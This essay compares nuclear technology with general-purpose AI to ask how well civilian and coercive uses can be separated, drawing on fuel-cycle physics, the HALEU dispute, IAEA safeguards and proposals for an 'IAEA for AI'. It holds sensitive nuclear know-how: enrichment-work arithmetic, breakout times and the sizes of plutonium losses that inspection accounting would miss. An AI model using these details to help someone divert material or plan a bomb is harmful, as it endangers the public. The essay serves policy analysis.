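# Separating civilian from coercive uses: nuclear power compared with general-purpose AI

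## What is being compared: nuclear fuel, AI models and the idea of separable uses

Nuclear power and artificial intelligence (AI) are dual-use technologies, meaning that they have civilian uses but can also be used for war or repression. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations and nine have nuclear weapons, so most countries with nuclear power do not have the weapons. Physical limits, inspections, treaties and export controls all help explain this. Since 2023, heads of AI companies and the Secretary-General of the United Nations have proposed governing AI on the nuclear model. How well that could work depends partly on whether the civilian and coercive uses of AI can be separated in the way that reactor fuel and bomb material can.

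### Fission and the fuel cycle

Reactors and atomic bombs both run on fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, starting a chain reaction. In a reactor at steady power, an average of one neutron from each fission causes another fission. The rest escape or are absorbed by other atoms, and control rods, which absorb neutrons, help keep the average at one. In a bomb, the average is well above one, and the reaction multiplies through dozens of generations in about a millionth of a second before the material blows itself apart.

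Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. When a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron, it turns over some days into plutonium-239, which is almost absent from nature and, like uranium-235, can sustain a chain reaction. Any power reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes plutonium, whether or not its owner has a use for it.

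The nuclear fuel cycle is uranium's path from the ground to final disposal. A mill concentrates the mined ore into a powder called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when gently heated. Enrichment then raises the share of uranium-235. Modern plants do this with centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin the gas and drive the slightly heavier uranium-238 molecules toward the wall. Each centrifuge changes the proportions only a little, so operators pass the gas through many in series. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. After the enriched uranium is converted to an oxide, a fabrication plant presses it into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal tubes.

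The fuel stays in the reactor for several years and comes out hot and intensely radioactive. Roughly 95% of this spent fuel is still uranium and about 1% is plutonium; most of the rest is fragments of split atoms. Operators cool it in pools of water, then store it or send it for reprocessing. At a reprocessing plant, workers behind heavy shielding chop up the fuel by remote control, dissolve it in acid and use solvents to extract the uranium and plutonium.

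Enrichment and reprocessing are the steps that can also produce material for a bomb. Centrifuges that make low-enriched uranium (LEU, under 20% uranium-235) can also make highly enriched uranium (HEU, 20% or more), up to the 90% or so that counts as weapons-grade, though the effort required is not proportional to the percentages. Reprocessing separates plutonium from the radioactive waste that makes spent fuel hard to steal or handle. The plutonium can then be used in fresh reactor fuel, as it is in France, or in a weapon. A country with reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plants buys its enriched fuel abroad, and any plutonium it has remains in its spent fuel.

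### What a general-purpose model is

A general-purpose model is a single trained AI system that can do many unrelated tasks on instruction, without being rebuilt for each one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, they run enormous amounts of text through the network, often along with images and computer code, and have it predict the next fragment at each point. A training program measures the error and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of these predictions, the network can continue almost any text sensibly. Continuing a half-finished proof or program sensibly takes some competence in mathematics or programming, so the network acquires those abilities too, without developers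 listing them in advance.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, improve at a skill such as coding, and decline certain requests. It changes the weights at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. When a user prompts a model, a computer runs the text through the weights to produce an answer, without changing them. A hospital clerk and an intelligence analyst can use the same weights seconds apart for quite different work. Developers also connect models to other software, in which case the answer may be a command that a machine carries out.

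How much control a developer has over the use of its model depends largely on who holds the weights. Many companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet, which lets them log requests, refuse some and close accounts. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter these open-weight models in private. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that very little can stop an openly released model from spreading, and that fine-tuning removes its guardrails easily and cheaply. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that once a model is open "the whole world can use it for anything".

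A model's weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost, but training an advanced model takes a great deal of compute, meaning computing work and the specialised chips that do it. Klyman and Piliero see this as the one fortunate resemblance between AI and nuclear technology, since both need finite physical inputs that few actors can supply.

### Coercive use and separability

Coercive use means using a technology to force or control people, whether through military force, policing and repression, mass surveillance or cyberattack. The term is broader than "military use" because a government can repress its own population without sending in the army. It covers legitimate uses as well as illegitimate ones, so a lawful arrest and a war of self-defence both count as coercive. In practice, the coercive use of nuclear technology is using, or threatening to use, one product, the bomb. AI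 has no such single product, and much of its coercive use is office work, such as sorting intercepted messages or matching faces to names.

The definition excludes accidents and the danger that an AI system escapes its operators' control. In the interview with Perrigo, Hassabis similarly distinguished "bad actors" who repurpose the technology from the risk that comes from increasingly autonomous systems themselves. Separating uses addresses only repurposing, so a country that prevented it completely could still have a reactor melt down or lose control of an AI system.

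Separability is the degree to which a society can allow a technology's civilian use while preventing, or reliably detecting, its coercive use. Three questions help to measure it:

- Is there a boundary in the thing itself, some technical difference between what serves civilians and what coerces?
- Can an outsider see someone crossing that boundary?
- How long does the crossing take?

A lorry shows how the answers can differ. The same lorry can carry flour or soldiers, and switching takes minutes, but anyone at the roadside can see the soldiers. A technology can therefore be fairly separable even if nothing in the technology itself divides its civilian from its coercive uses, as long as those uses are easy to see. If the use is hidden as well, an outsider has to watch what people do with the technology, which is more intrusive than counting objects. Arms control scholars call the ease of telling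 military from civilian use "distinguishability". They pair it with "integration", the extent to which a technology is used throughout both the armed forces and the civilian economy.

The time a state needs to convert civilian assets to coercive use matters only relative to how quickly others can detect the change and respond. A two-month conversion leaves time to act if inspectors visit every two weeks, but not if they visit once a year. Nuclear analysts use "breakout time" for the time a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb from its civilian material and facilities. A state that could do this quickly but has not done so has "latency". The term can also apply to AI, for any civilian asset that a government could use for coercion at short notice.

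Rules can also separate uses that the technology itself does not. A contract may forbid a customer to use a model for surveillance, just as a treaty may forbid a state to build a weapon with facilities it lawfully owns. How well such rules work depends on whether others can detect a breach and are willing to act on it.

### The call for an "IAEA for AI"

Most proposals refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the IAEA, it was created in 1957 and grew out of "Atoms for Peace", US President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations. Its two jobs are to spread the civilian benefits of nuclear technology and to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks, called safeguards, consist of measuring, sealing, filming and inspecting.

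Scholars were discussing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI governance before any company did; *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites examples from 2019 and 2021. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Röhrlich, recounts how the idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate. Later that month, Altman and two colleagues set out the proposal in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which uses "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond even human-level systems. An international authority would oversee any effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking compute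 and energy use would help it find such efforts. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

The IAEA uses safeguards to police the line between peaceful and military use, whereas the authority OpenAI proposed would police the line between very powerful systems and lesser ones, because of concern about existential risk. It could pass a system as safe without ruling on whether a government may use it to watch its citizens.

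António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a press conference on 12 June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). In an interview that October for The Guardian's *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (2023), Hassabis proposed starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports on the state of the science. OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis* quotes him on the later steps, which were an international AI safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA that "actually audits these things".

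Altman repeated the comparison at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). That July he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and make AI available to the nations and companies that follow its rules. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists the IAEA among his models for the forum, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards. His offer of access in return for compliance recalls Atoms for Peace. Later in July Hassabis turned to a different approach, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a version of FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation. Chesterman and Hall (2026) responded to Altman by calling for a properly international agency, arguing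 that AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in an interview reported by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he is no great supporter of "AI governance" because it is almost impossible to follow what is happening in Russia, China and the United States at once. He does want some common criteria and minimum guarantees worked out with the leading companies. The report's headline, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), translates as "Grossi opposed global control of artificial intelligence", which is stronger than his quoted words.

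### How scholars use the nuclear analogy

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to say something about governing AI. She found 43, which fall into four areas. Some cover the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control the atom. Their usual cautionary example is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Others borrow from deterrence theory. A 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers refrain from rushing to build superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. A third group covers treaties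 and agencies, especially the IAEA. The newest work concerns domestic safety rules and takes from nuclear regulation the principle that an operator must show in advance that risks stay below a set limit.

The objections Hatz collects are mostly about differences between the two technologies. AI has uses across the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. Software is hard to detect and changes quickly. Private firms lead its development, and governments share no view of the danger comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. Several authors add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. A few are more hopeful. Baker, writing in 2023, thinks that checking compliance with AI treaties could become about as manageable as it proved for nuclear arms, if inspectors concentrate on chips and the methods are ready in time.

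Hatz replies to the critics that much of this scholarship does not need the technologies to be alike. It draws on the nuclear case for a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, cautionary tales, and some licence to discuss radical schemes. Hatz adds that finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. The reply is reasonable, but the selection criteria favour it. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations, so a scholar who examined the analogy and simply discarded it would not be among the 43. And if the lessons lie in the differences, getting those differences right matters a great deal. The civilian–military boundary is not one of the four areas and comes up mainly under verification, where Hickey, in a 2024 study, argues that future inspections depend on making permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart.

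Klyman and Piliero draw the sharpest contrast, writing that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use, while no "mode" separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. They place the nuclear line at enrichment to bomb-grade and at reprocessing, and say that neither has a peaceful purpose. That is too strong, since France reprocesses spent fuel to recycle plutonium for its power stations. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, disputes that the nuclear lines are hard at all. She argues that most proliferation crises involved opposing views of where the line lay, and that today's thresholds came out of political, legal and technical bargaining over what states would accept. Bargaining cannot fully explain the thresholds, however, because a fuel pellet with 4% uranium-235 will not make a nuclear explosion whatever governments agree.

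## How enrichment levels and plutonium quality divide reactor fuel from bomb material

Power-reactor fuel cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its chain reaction depends on slow neutrons, and a bomb has no time to slow them. Neutrons leave a split nucleus at high speed, and a fast neutron has a poor chance of splitting the next uranium-235 nucleus it meets. Reactors use a moderator, usually ordinary water, whose light atoms slow the neutrons down. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that the chain reaction keeps going even when 96 of every 100 uranium atoms are uranium-238. Fast neutrons in the same fuel mostly hit uranium-238, which seldom splits and mostly slows or absorbs them, so a chain reaction that relies on fast neutrons dies out however much fuel there is.

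A fast chain reaction becomes possible at about 6% uranium-235, according to *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, a 2024 policy article in Science by Kemp, Lyman and colleagues. Just above that level, a weapon would need a prohibitively large mass of uranium. The required mass falls gradually as enrichment rises, with no second threshold. Ordinary reactor fuel therefore cannot sustain a fast chain reaction, but there is no physical threshold at which more enriched uranium becomes a practical danger.

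### Where the 20% and 90% lines come from

Governments chose the 20% line, and the history that Kemp and colleagues tell supports much of Röhrlich's claim that such thresholds came from bargaining. In 1954 the United States wanted to export research reactors under Atoms for Peace, and its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied how useful uranium of various enrichments would be to a bomb-maker. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded from this study that uranium enriched below 10% was not usable in weapons in any quantity, and that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% was of "weapon significance" if a country had enough of it. The commission still allowed exports up to 20%, partly because reactors running on less enriched fuel would have cost more, but it kept each export below the quantity significant for weapons.

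The original limit set both a percentage and an amount, but the amount was later dropped. After a new study in the mid-1960s, the commission wrote domestic security rules that exempted uranium enriched to less than 20%, in any quantity. In 1979 its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), used the same figure in its physical protection rule. The reasons remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators saw little danger in a material that only research reactors used, a few kilograms at a time, and that the industry then expected to run on plutonium, a much better bomb material. J. Carson Mark, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10% was usable in weapons.

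The 90% figure is a looser threshold, because "weapons-grade" describes the enrichment that weapons programmes have generally preferred. Less enriched uranium can also be used in a weapon, so governments treat all uranium enriched to 20% or more as directly usable in one. A programme that has reached 60% has little reason to stop there, because enriching from 60% to 90% takes so little extra work.

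### How the work of enrichment adds up

Enrichment companies measure their effort in separative work units (SWU). A plant takes in a stream of uranium, the feed, and splits it into a richer product and a poorer remainder, the tails. The work this takes is

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf)

where P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and xp, xt and xf are the shares of uranium-235 in each. V, the value function, assigns a number to each composition:

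V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

The value function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture approaches pure U-235 or pure U-238. Because no uranium is lost in enrichment, the feed mass is F = P·(xp − xt)/(xf − xt) and the tails mass is T = F − P, where P is the product mass and xf, xp and xt are the U-235 fractions of the feed, product and tails.

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and leaves tails of 0.3%. It needs 218.2 kg of feed and produces 217.2 kg of tails. V comes to 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The three terms of the formula are then 1.8, 1,253.8 and 1,062.6, and the total is about 193 SWU. If the feed is uranium that someone has already enriched, the same calculation gives much smaller answers:

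| Feed | Feed needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share of the 193 SWU already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 218 kg | 193 SWU | none |
| Power-reactor fuel (4.5%) | 21 kg | 60 SWU | 69% |
| Top of the LEU range (20%) | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98% |

Enrichment percentages are misleading because they measure the share of uranium-235, while the work lies in removing uranium-238. Making 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium requires removing 217 kg of material. Enriching to 4.5% removes 197 kg of that, and by 20% only about 3.6 kg remain to be removed. A country that has enriched uranium to 20%, which is still within the civilian category, has done nine-tenths of the work of making weapons-grade material. At 60%, the level at which Iran built up a stockpile from 2021, almost none of the work remains.

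Reactor fuel and bomb material differ clearly in composition, but the effort needed to get from one to the other doesn't divide them as clearly. An inspector with a mass spectrometer can tell 4% enriched uranium from 90% without knowing the owner's plans, whereas no one can make a comparable distinction by examining an AI model's weights. The spectrometer reading shows only the uranium's current enrichment, however, and gives little assurance about how soon it could be enriched further.

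An operator can switch the same centrifuges from reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium by connecting them differently or sending the gas through again, though this loses some time and efficiency. A plant's size does not show whether it is meant for fuel or weapons. A large power reactor takes roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, which requires about 125,000 SWU at 6.2 SWU per kilogram of 4.5% uranium. The same effort would yield some 650 kg of 90% uranium, enough for more than twenty bombs by the IAEA's working figure. A plant one twentieth as large would be almost useless to a power company but could still produce enough uranium for a bomb a year. Other governments therefore worry more about a small enrichment plant in a country with few reactors than about a large one in a country with many.

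### Plutonium from power reactors

Uranium-238 makes a good diluent because it is a poor explosive. Plutonium has no equivalent isotope, though some plutonium mixtures are more awkward to use in a bomb than others, depending mainly on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor.

Plutonium-239 forms first and remains exposed to neutrons in the reactor. When a neutron strikes a plutonium-239 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, but about a quarter of the time it absorbs the neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Further captures turn some of that into plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. A weapons programme removes its fuel after weeks or months, while plutonium-240 still makes up less than 7% of the plutonium. Specialists call this mixture weapons-grade. A power company leaves the fuel in for several years to get the energy it has paid for. By then, a little over half of the plutonium is plutonium-239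 and about a quarter is plutonium-240, a mixture known as reactor-grade.

Making weapons-grade plutonium requires removing fuel from a reactor early, and outsiders can watch for this. Most power reactors have to shut down before anyone can take fuel out, so an operator who wanted weapons-grade plutonium would have to shut down far more often than generating electricity requires. Some designs, including Canada's CANDU reactors, refuel while running, which makes early removal much harder to notice from outside.

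People have long disputed whether reactor-grade plutonium could be used in a bomb. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously, which can start the chain reaction too soon and weaken the explosion. Other isotopes in the mixture add heat and radiation. Nobody disputes that these properties make it a worse bomb material. But in a 1997 assessment quoted by Kemp and colleagues, the US Department of Energy said that even a country or group with first-generation weapons technology could use it and count on a yield of "one or a few kilotons". That is well below the 15 kilotons of the Hiroshima bomb, but still enough to destroy the centre of a city. Kemp and colleagues add that reactor-grade plutonium has already worked in a bomb, citing the department's account of a US underground test.

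The 1962 American test proves less than it seems. Officials at the time called any plutonium with more than 7% plutonium-240 reactor-grade, and the government has never published the exact composition of the material used. It may have been much closer to weapons-grade than the plutonium from a modern power station. Sceptics, many of them in countries and companies that recycle plutonium, also point out that no country is known to have built an arsenal from reactor-grade material. But that record shows what weapons programmes prefer, since a government able to run a reactor to make weapons plutonium has no reason to accept worse material. A government that has only spent power-reactor fuel might have to. The sceptics have produced no rebuttal as authoritative as the 1997 assessment, which came from the department that designs American weapons.

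Despite the dispute over plutonium quality, IAEA safeguards treat all grades of plutonium alike, except material that is at least 80% plutonium-238, an isotope that generates too much heat for use in weapons. In practice, then, a power station's plutonium stays out of weapons because it remains in intensely radioactive spent fuel. Once a reprocessing plant has extracted it, its quality is a weak barrier.

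### Denaturing, the hope of 1946

The first plan for controlling atomic energy, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946, rested partly on the belief that the right composition could make fissile material safe. A board of consultants wrote it for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson of the State Department. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, led the board, and Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos, was its leading physicist.

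The consultants concluded that if countries ran their own plutonium-producing reactors, no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion to war. But both bombs and power needed uranium, and the consultants wrote that the problem would have been "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could be had from clay or iron. They therefore proposed to sort activities into "dangerous" ones, which an international authority would own and run, and "safe" ones, which it would leave to countries and companies.

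An activity counted as dangerous if it solved, or with subtle changes could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and weapons research were therefore dangerous, while medical tracers and small research reactors were safe. Large power reactors would have been dangerous, but the consultants thought many could be made safe by "denaturing" the fuel. This meant mixing in another isotope of the same element, which would make the material unsuitable for explosives but still usable for power. Because isotopes of one element behave alike chemically, chemical processing could not remove the denaturant. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel of one such reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons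 from it.

The consultants acknowledged that the scheme was limited because denatured fuel had to come from plants that were themselves dangerous. For every kilowatt from a safe reactor, about one more would come from an international one. They also warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to keep re-examining it would not deserve confidence.

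The public heard a simpler account of denaturing. Time magazine called it the "heart & soul" of the plan. Within two weeks of the report's publication, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gathered twelve of its scientists, including Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe, to correct the impression. In a statement released by the State Department (1946) on 9 April, the scientists wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and that for some materials it would make a weapon less effective but still possible. To reverse denaturing, a country would have to build and run isotope-separation plants, which would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed, it would take some months.

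Denaturing failed for plutonium and partly succeeded for uranium. The denaturant for plutonium was to be plutonium-240, but spent power-reactor fuel now contains plutonium with a large share of that isotope, and the Department of Energy judged this mixture usable in weapons. The denaturant for uranium is uranium-238, so LEU is in effect denatured uranium. It works as long as the holder cannot enrich it. In 1946 the only isotope-separation plants were enormous American ones, so the scientists could count on a delay of years while another country built its own. About a dozen countries now have enrichment plants, and for them the delay depends on how many centrifuges they have and how enriched their stock already is (see the table above).

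The plan was never tried. It depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the US government changed it into the Baruch Plan, which failed. As a result, the world got denatured fuel without the international authority that was supposed to own the plants producing it.

### The dispute over HALEU

The consultants' warning that the line would move has come true in the last few years with high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Most writers define HALEU as uranium containing 5 to 20% uranium-235, though Kemp and colleagues start at 10%. Many new reactor designs need it. The smallest lose so many neutrons that they cannot start up on ordinary fuel, and others use it to run longer between refuellings. Designers favour 19.75%, just under the legal limit. According to Maize, in *Nuclear industry, academics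 duel over HALEU and weapons*, TerraPower's planned Natrium reactor will use fuel averaging 18.5%, and Oklo's Aurora reactor 19.75%. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, puts the amounts of HALEU needed at hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

Kemp and colleagues argue that, with these amounts, the half of the 1954 rule that regulators dropped matters again. They calculate from open sources that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon, and conclude that a single new reactor may hold enough for one. They write that countries with such fuel "would be only days away from a bomb" and that the sharp distinction between peaceful and other nuclear programmes would be gone. They want American weapons laboratories to review the question again and independent scientists to check the result. On present evidence, they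 would limit power-reactor fuel to somewhere below 10 to 12% enrichment. Failing that, they would have regulators require the same security for large quantities of HALEU as for plutonium and HEU.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, disputed both the danger and the remedy described by Kemp and colleagues. It replied that research reactors around the world had run on HALEU for over sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It also argued that making an explosive from advanced reactor fuels would be very hard and for some types impossible, and that the United States should not change an international threshold on its own. The society accused Kemp and colleagues of calling any uranium weapons-usable if it has a finite critical mass, meaning that some amount of it can sustain a chain reaction. That is not quite fair, since they say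 such a mass exists from about 6% enrichment but draw the line at 10 to 12%. The complaint about "days" is better founded, because Kemp and colleagues give no calculation for that timescale, which can only hold for a country that has everything else ready and fuel in a form it can quickly convert.

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, were also unconvinced. They would set the enrichment limit by weighing risks against benefits, and they think a lower limit would seriously harm nuclear technology, whereas Kemp and colleagues had expected only modest economic consequences.

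The sixty-year record is the weakest part of the defence. In a further exchange that Maize reports, Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel answered that the existing standards date from a time when HALEU went to research reactors in small quantities. A good record with a few kilograms is weak evidence about handling several tonnes. They answered the charge of unilateralism by saying that nuclear security is each country's own responsibility, and that the United States had also set the early standards for HALEU.

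Much of the argument over whether HALEU can be used directly in a bomb depends on classified weapons physics, which outsiders cannot settle. But the SWU formula implies that even if it can't, a country with tonnes of 19.75% fuel and a modest enrichment plant would already have nine-tenths of the enrichment work for bomb material done, against about two-thirds with ordinary fuel. Widespread HALEU therefore shortens the warning time before a country with centrifuges could make a bomb. For a country without them, or a terrorist group, the risk depends on whether HALEU can be used directly.

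The US government has taken the worry seriously without accepting the proposed limit. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025), as head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, said that the risk depends on the reactor type and the amount and form of the fuel as well as its enrichment. She added that her agency, which looks after American nuclear weapons, was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies.

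American security rules sort nuclear material into three categories, and HALEU can rank no higher than the middle one, Category II, whose requirements date from 1979. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered extra protection at fuel plants holding Category I or III material, but not for Category II, which only research and other non-power reactors then held. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed extra protection for Category II as part of a wider package of rule changes. New holders would have to keep the material in a controlled area, be able to delay a bulk theft, and detect a theft "promptly"; the old standard was "early" detection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticizes most of the package for loosening security at reactors but calls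 this provision a "bright spot".

It still falls short of Category I, which requires operators to prevent theft altogether and which Kemp and colleagues wanted for large quantities. A rule against theft also doesn't stop a government from using its own fuel in a weapon. Enrichment plants do keep a special status in American licensing. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would let companies begin building most fuel-cycle plants, but not enrichment plants, before they have a licence.

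HALEU deployment is at an early stage, and scarcity has so far limited the fuel's spread more than regulation has. American companies still cannot buy HALEU commercially from domestic suppliers, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026), so the Department of Energy allocates material from its own sources. The department made eight conditional awards to reactor and fuel developers in two rounds in 2025. The industry around the fuel is growing, though. In July 2026, the NRC cleared a plant in Richland, Washington, to manufacture TRISO, a coated-particle fuel that several of the new designs use, according to World Nuclear News' *TRISO approval, HALEU pact advance US nuclear fuel* (2026).

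In a third round that month, the department promised HALEU to NASA for a reactor on a spacecraft bound for Mars, and to Radiant Industries for a small reactor at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. The department set up the programme in 2020 to supply civilian research and commerce, but World Nuclear News quotes Radiant's chief nuclear officer on the base's "national security requirement for resilient power". The fuel at Buckley will still count as LEU, because the 20% limit is based on how suitable uranium is for a bomb, regardless of who uses the electricity.

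## How inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian

Inspectors can use a mass spectrometer to tell reactor fuel from bomb material, but only for uranium that the owner lets them see. IAEA inspectors do this work in almost every country that has nuclear material and has promised, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), not to make weapons. Each of these countries signs a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material. The inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of this material early enough for others to respond, and to deter diversion through the risk of being caught.

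### From declaration to conclusion

The country first declares its nuclear facilities, describes their layouts, and lists the material inside. Inspectors walk through each plant to check it against the declared layout, because an undeclared pipe could be used to remove material. From then on, the country keeps accounts and reports every receipt, shipment and loss.

For accounting, each plant consists of one or more material balance areas. Each area is enclosed enough for the operator to measure all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or is inside it. A power station is usually a single area, while a reprocessing plant may have separate ones for incoming spent fuel, the chemical process and the plutonium store. About once a year the operator takes an inventory of each area and inspectors check the result.

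At a reactor, the uranium is in fuel assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors mostly count them. In the cooling pool, they can also look for the faint blue glow that spent fuel, unlike a dummy assembly, produces in water. Enrichment and fuel plants handle uranium as gas and powder, so inspectors weigh the containers, measure enrichment from the gamma rays that pass through the container walls, and send small samples to IAEA laboratories near Vienna.

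They measure a random selection. If a store holds N containers and a thief would have to empty d of them to get a significant quantity, the number to measure is roughly

n = N·(1 − β^(1/d))

where β is the chance of missing every empty container that the inspectors are willing to accept. With 100 containers, five of them emptied, and a β of 10%, inspectors need to measure 37.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. Cameras in tamper-evident housings record movements around storage areas and spent fuel pools. Inspectors call the resulting unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and it allows them to trust an old measurement without repeating it. If the record has a gap, they have to measure again.

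Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect uranium particles. Enrichment plants shed particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which are very hard to clean away, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single one. In January 2023, samples from the Fordow plant, where Iran had declared enrichment of up to 60%, contained particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the IAEA eventually accepted that this was possible. The method can detect a trace of very highly enriched uranium, but it can't show how much someone made or why.

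Every year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each country. The basic conclusion is that the nuclear material the country declared has stayed in peaceful use.

### Significant quantities and timeliness

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make one bomb. For each kind of material, the agency also has a timeliness goal, the period within which it aims to detect a diversion. It bases these goals on estimates of how long a country would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

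| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal | Estimated time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide |
| HEU | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months | 1–3 months |
| LEU | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year | 3–12 months |

The quantities allow for losses in manufacture and are not especially cautious. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less. The timeliness goals are even looser for the most dangerous materials. A country that took HEU the day after a monthly inspection could have bomb parts ready before the next one.

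Breakout time depends on the significant quantity and on how much enrichment work remains. Analysts usually estimate how soon a country could produce 25 kg of uranium-235 in weapons-grade form, which is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. On the SWU figures given earlier, an enrichment plant with a twenty-fifth of the capacity needed to fuel one large reactor would take about thirteen months starting from natural uranium, four months from reactor fuel, and nine days from uranium enriched to 60%. Annual checks on LEU would therefore be far too infrequent in a country with centrifuges, and inspectors visit enrichment plants much more often, sometimes unannounced.

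### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period the books and the physical stock almost never agree exactly. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Some plutonium sticks to the insides of pipes, some goes out with the waste, and every instrument has an error. A figure above zero for material unaccounted for (MUF) is therefore normal, and inspectors have to decide whether it is too large to be explained by these losses and errors.

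Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. At a plant that size, an overall measurement error of 1% would give the annual material unaccounted for (MUF) a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors tolerate a false alarm in one year out of twenty, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, about 132 kg. The theft of 8 kg, enough for a bomb, would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing a theft, about 263 kg would have to be missing, enough for more than thirty bombs.

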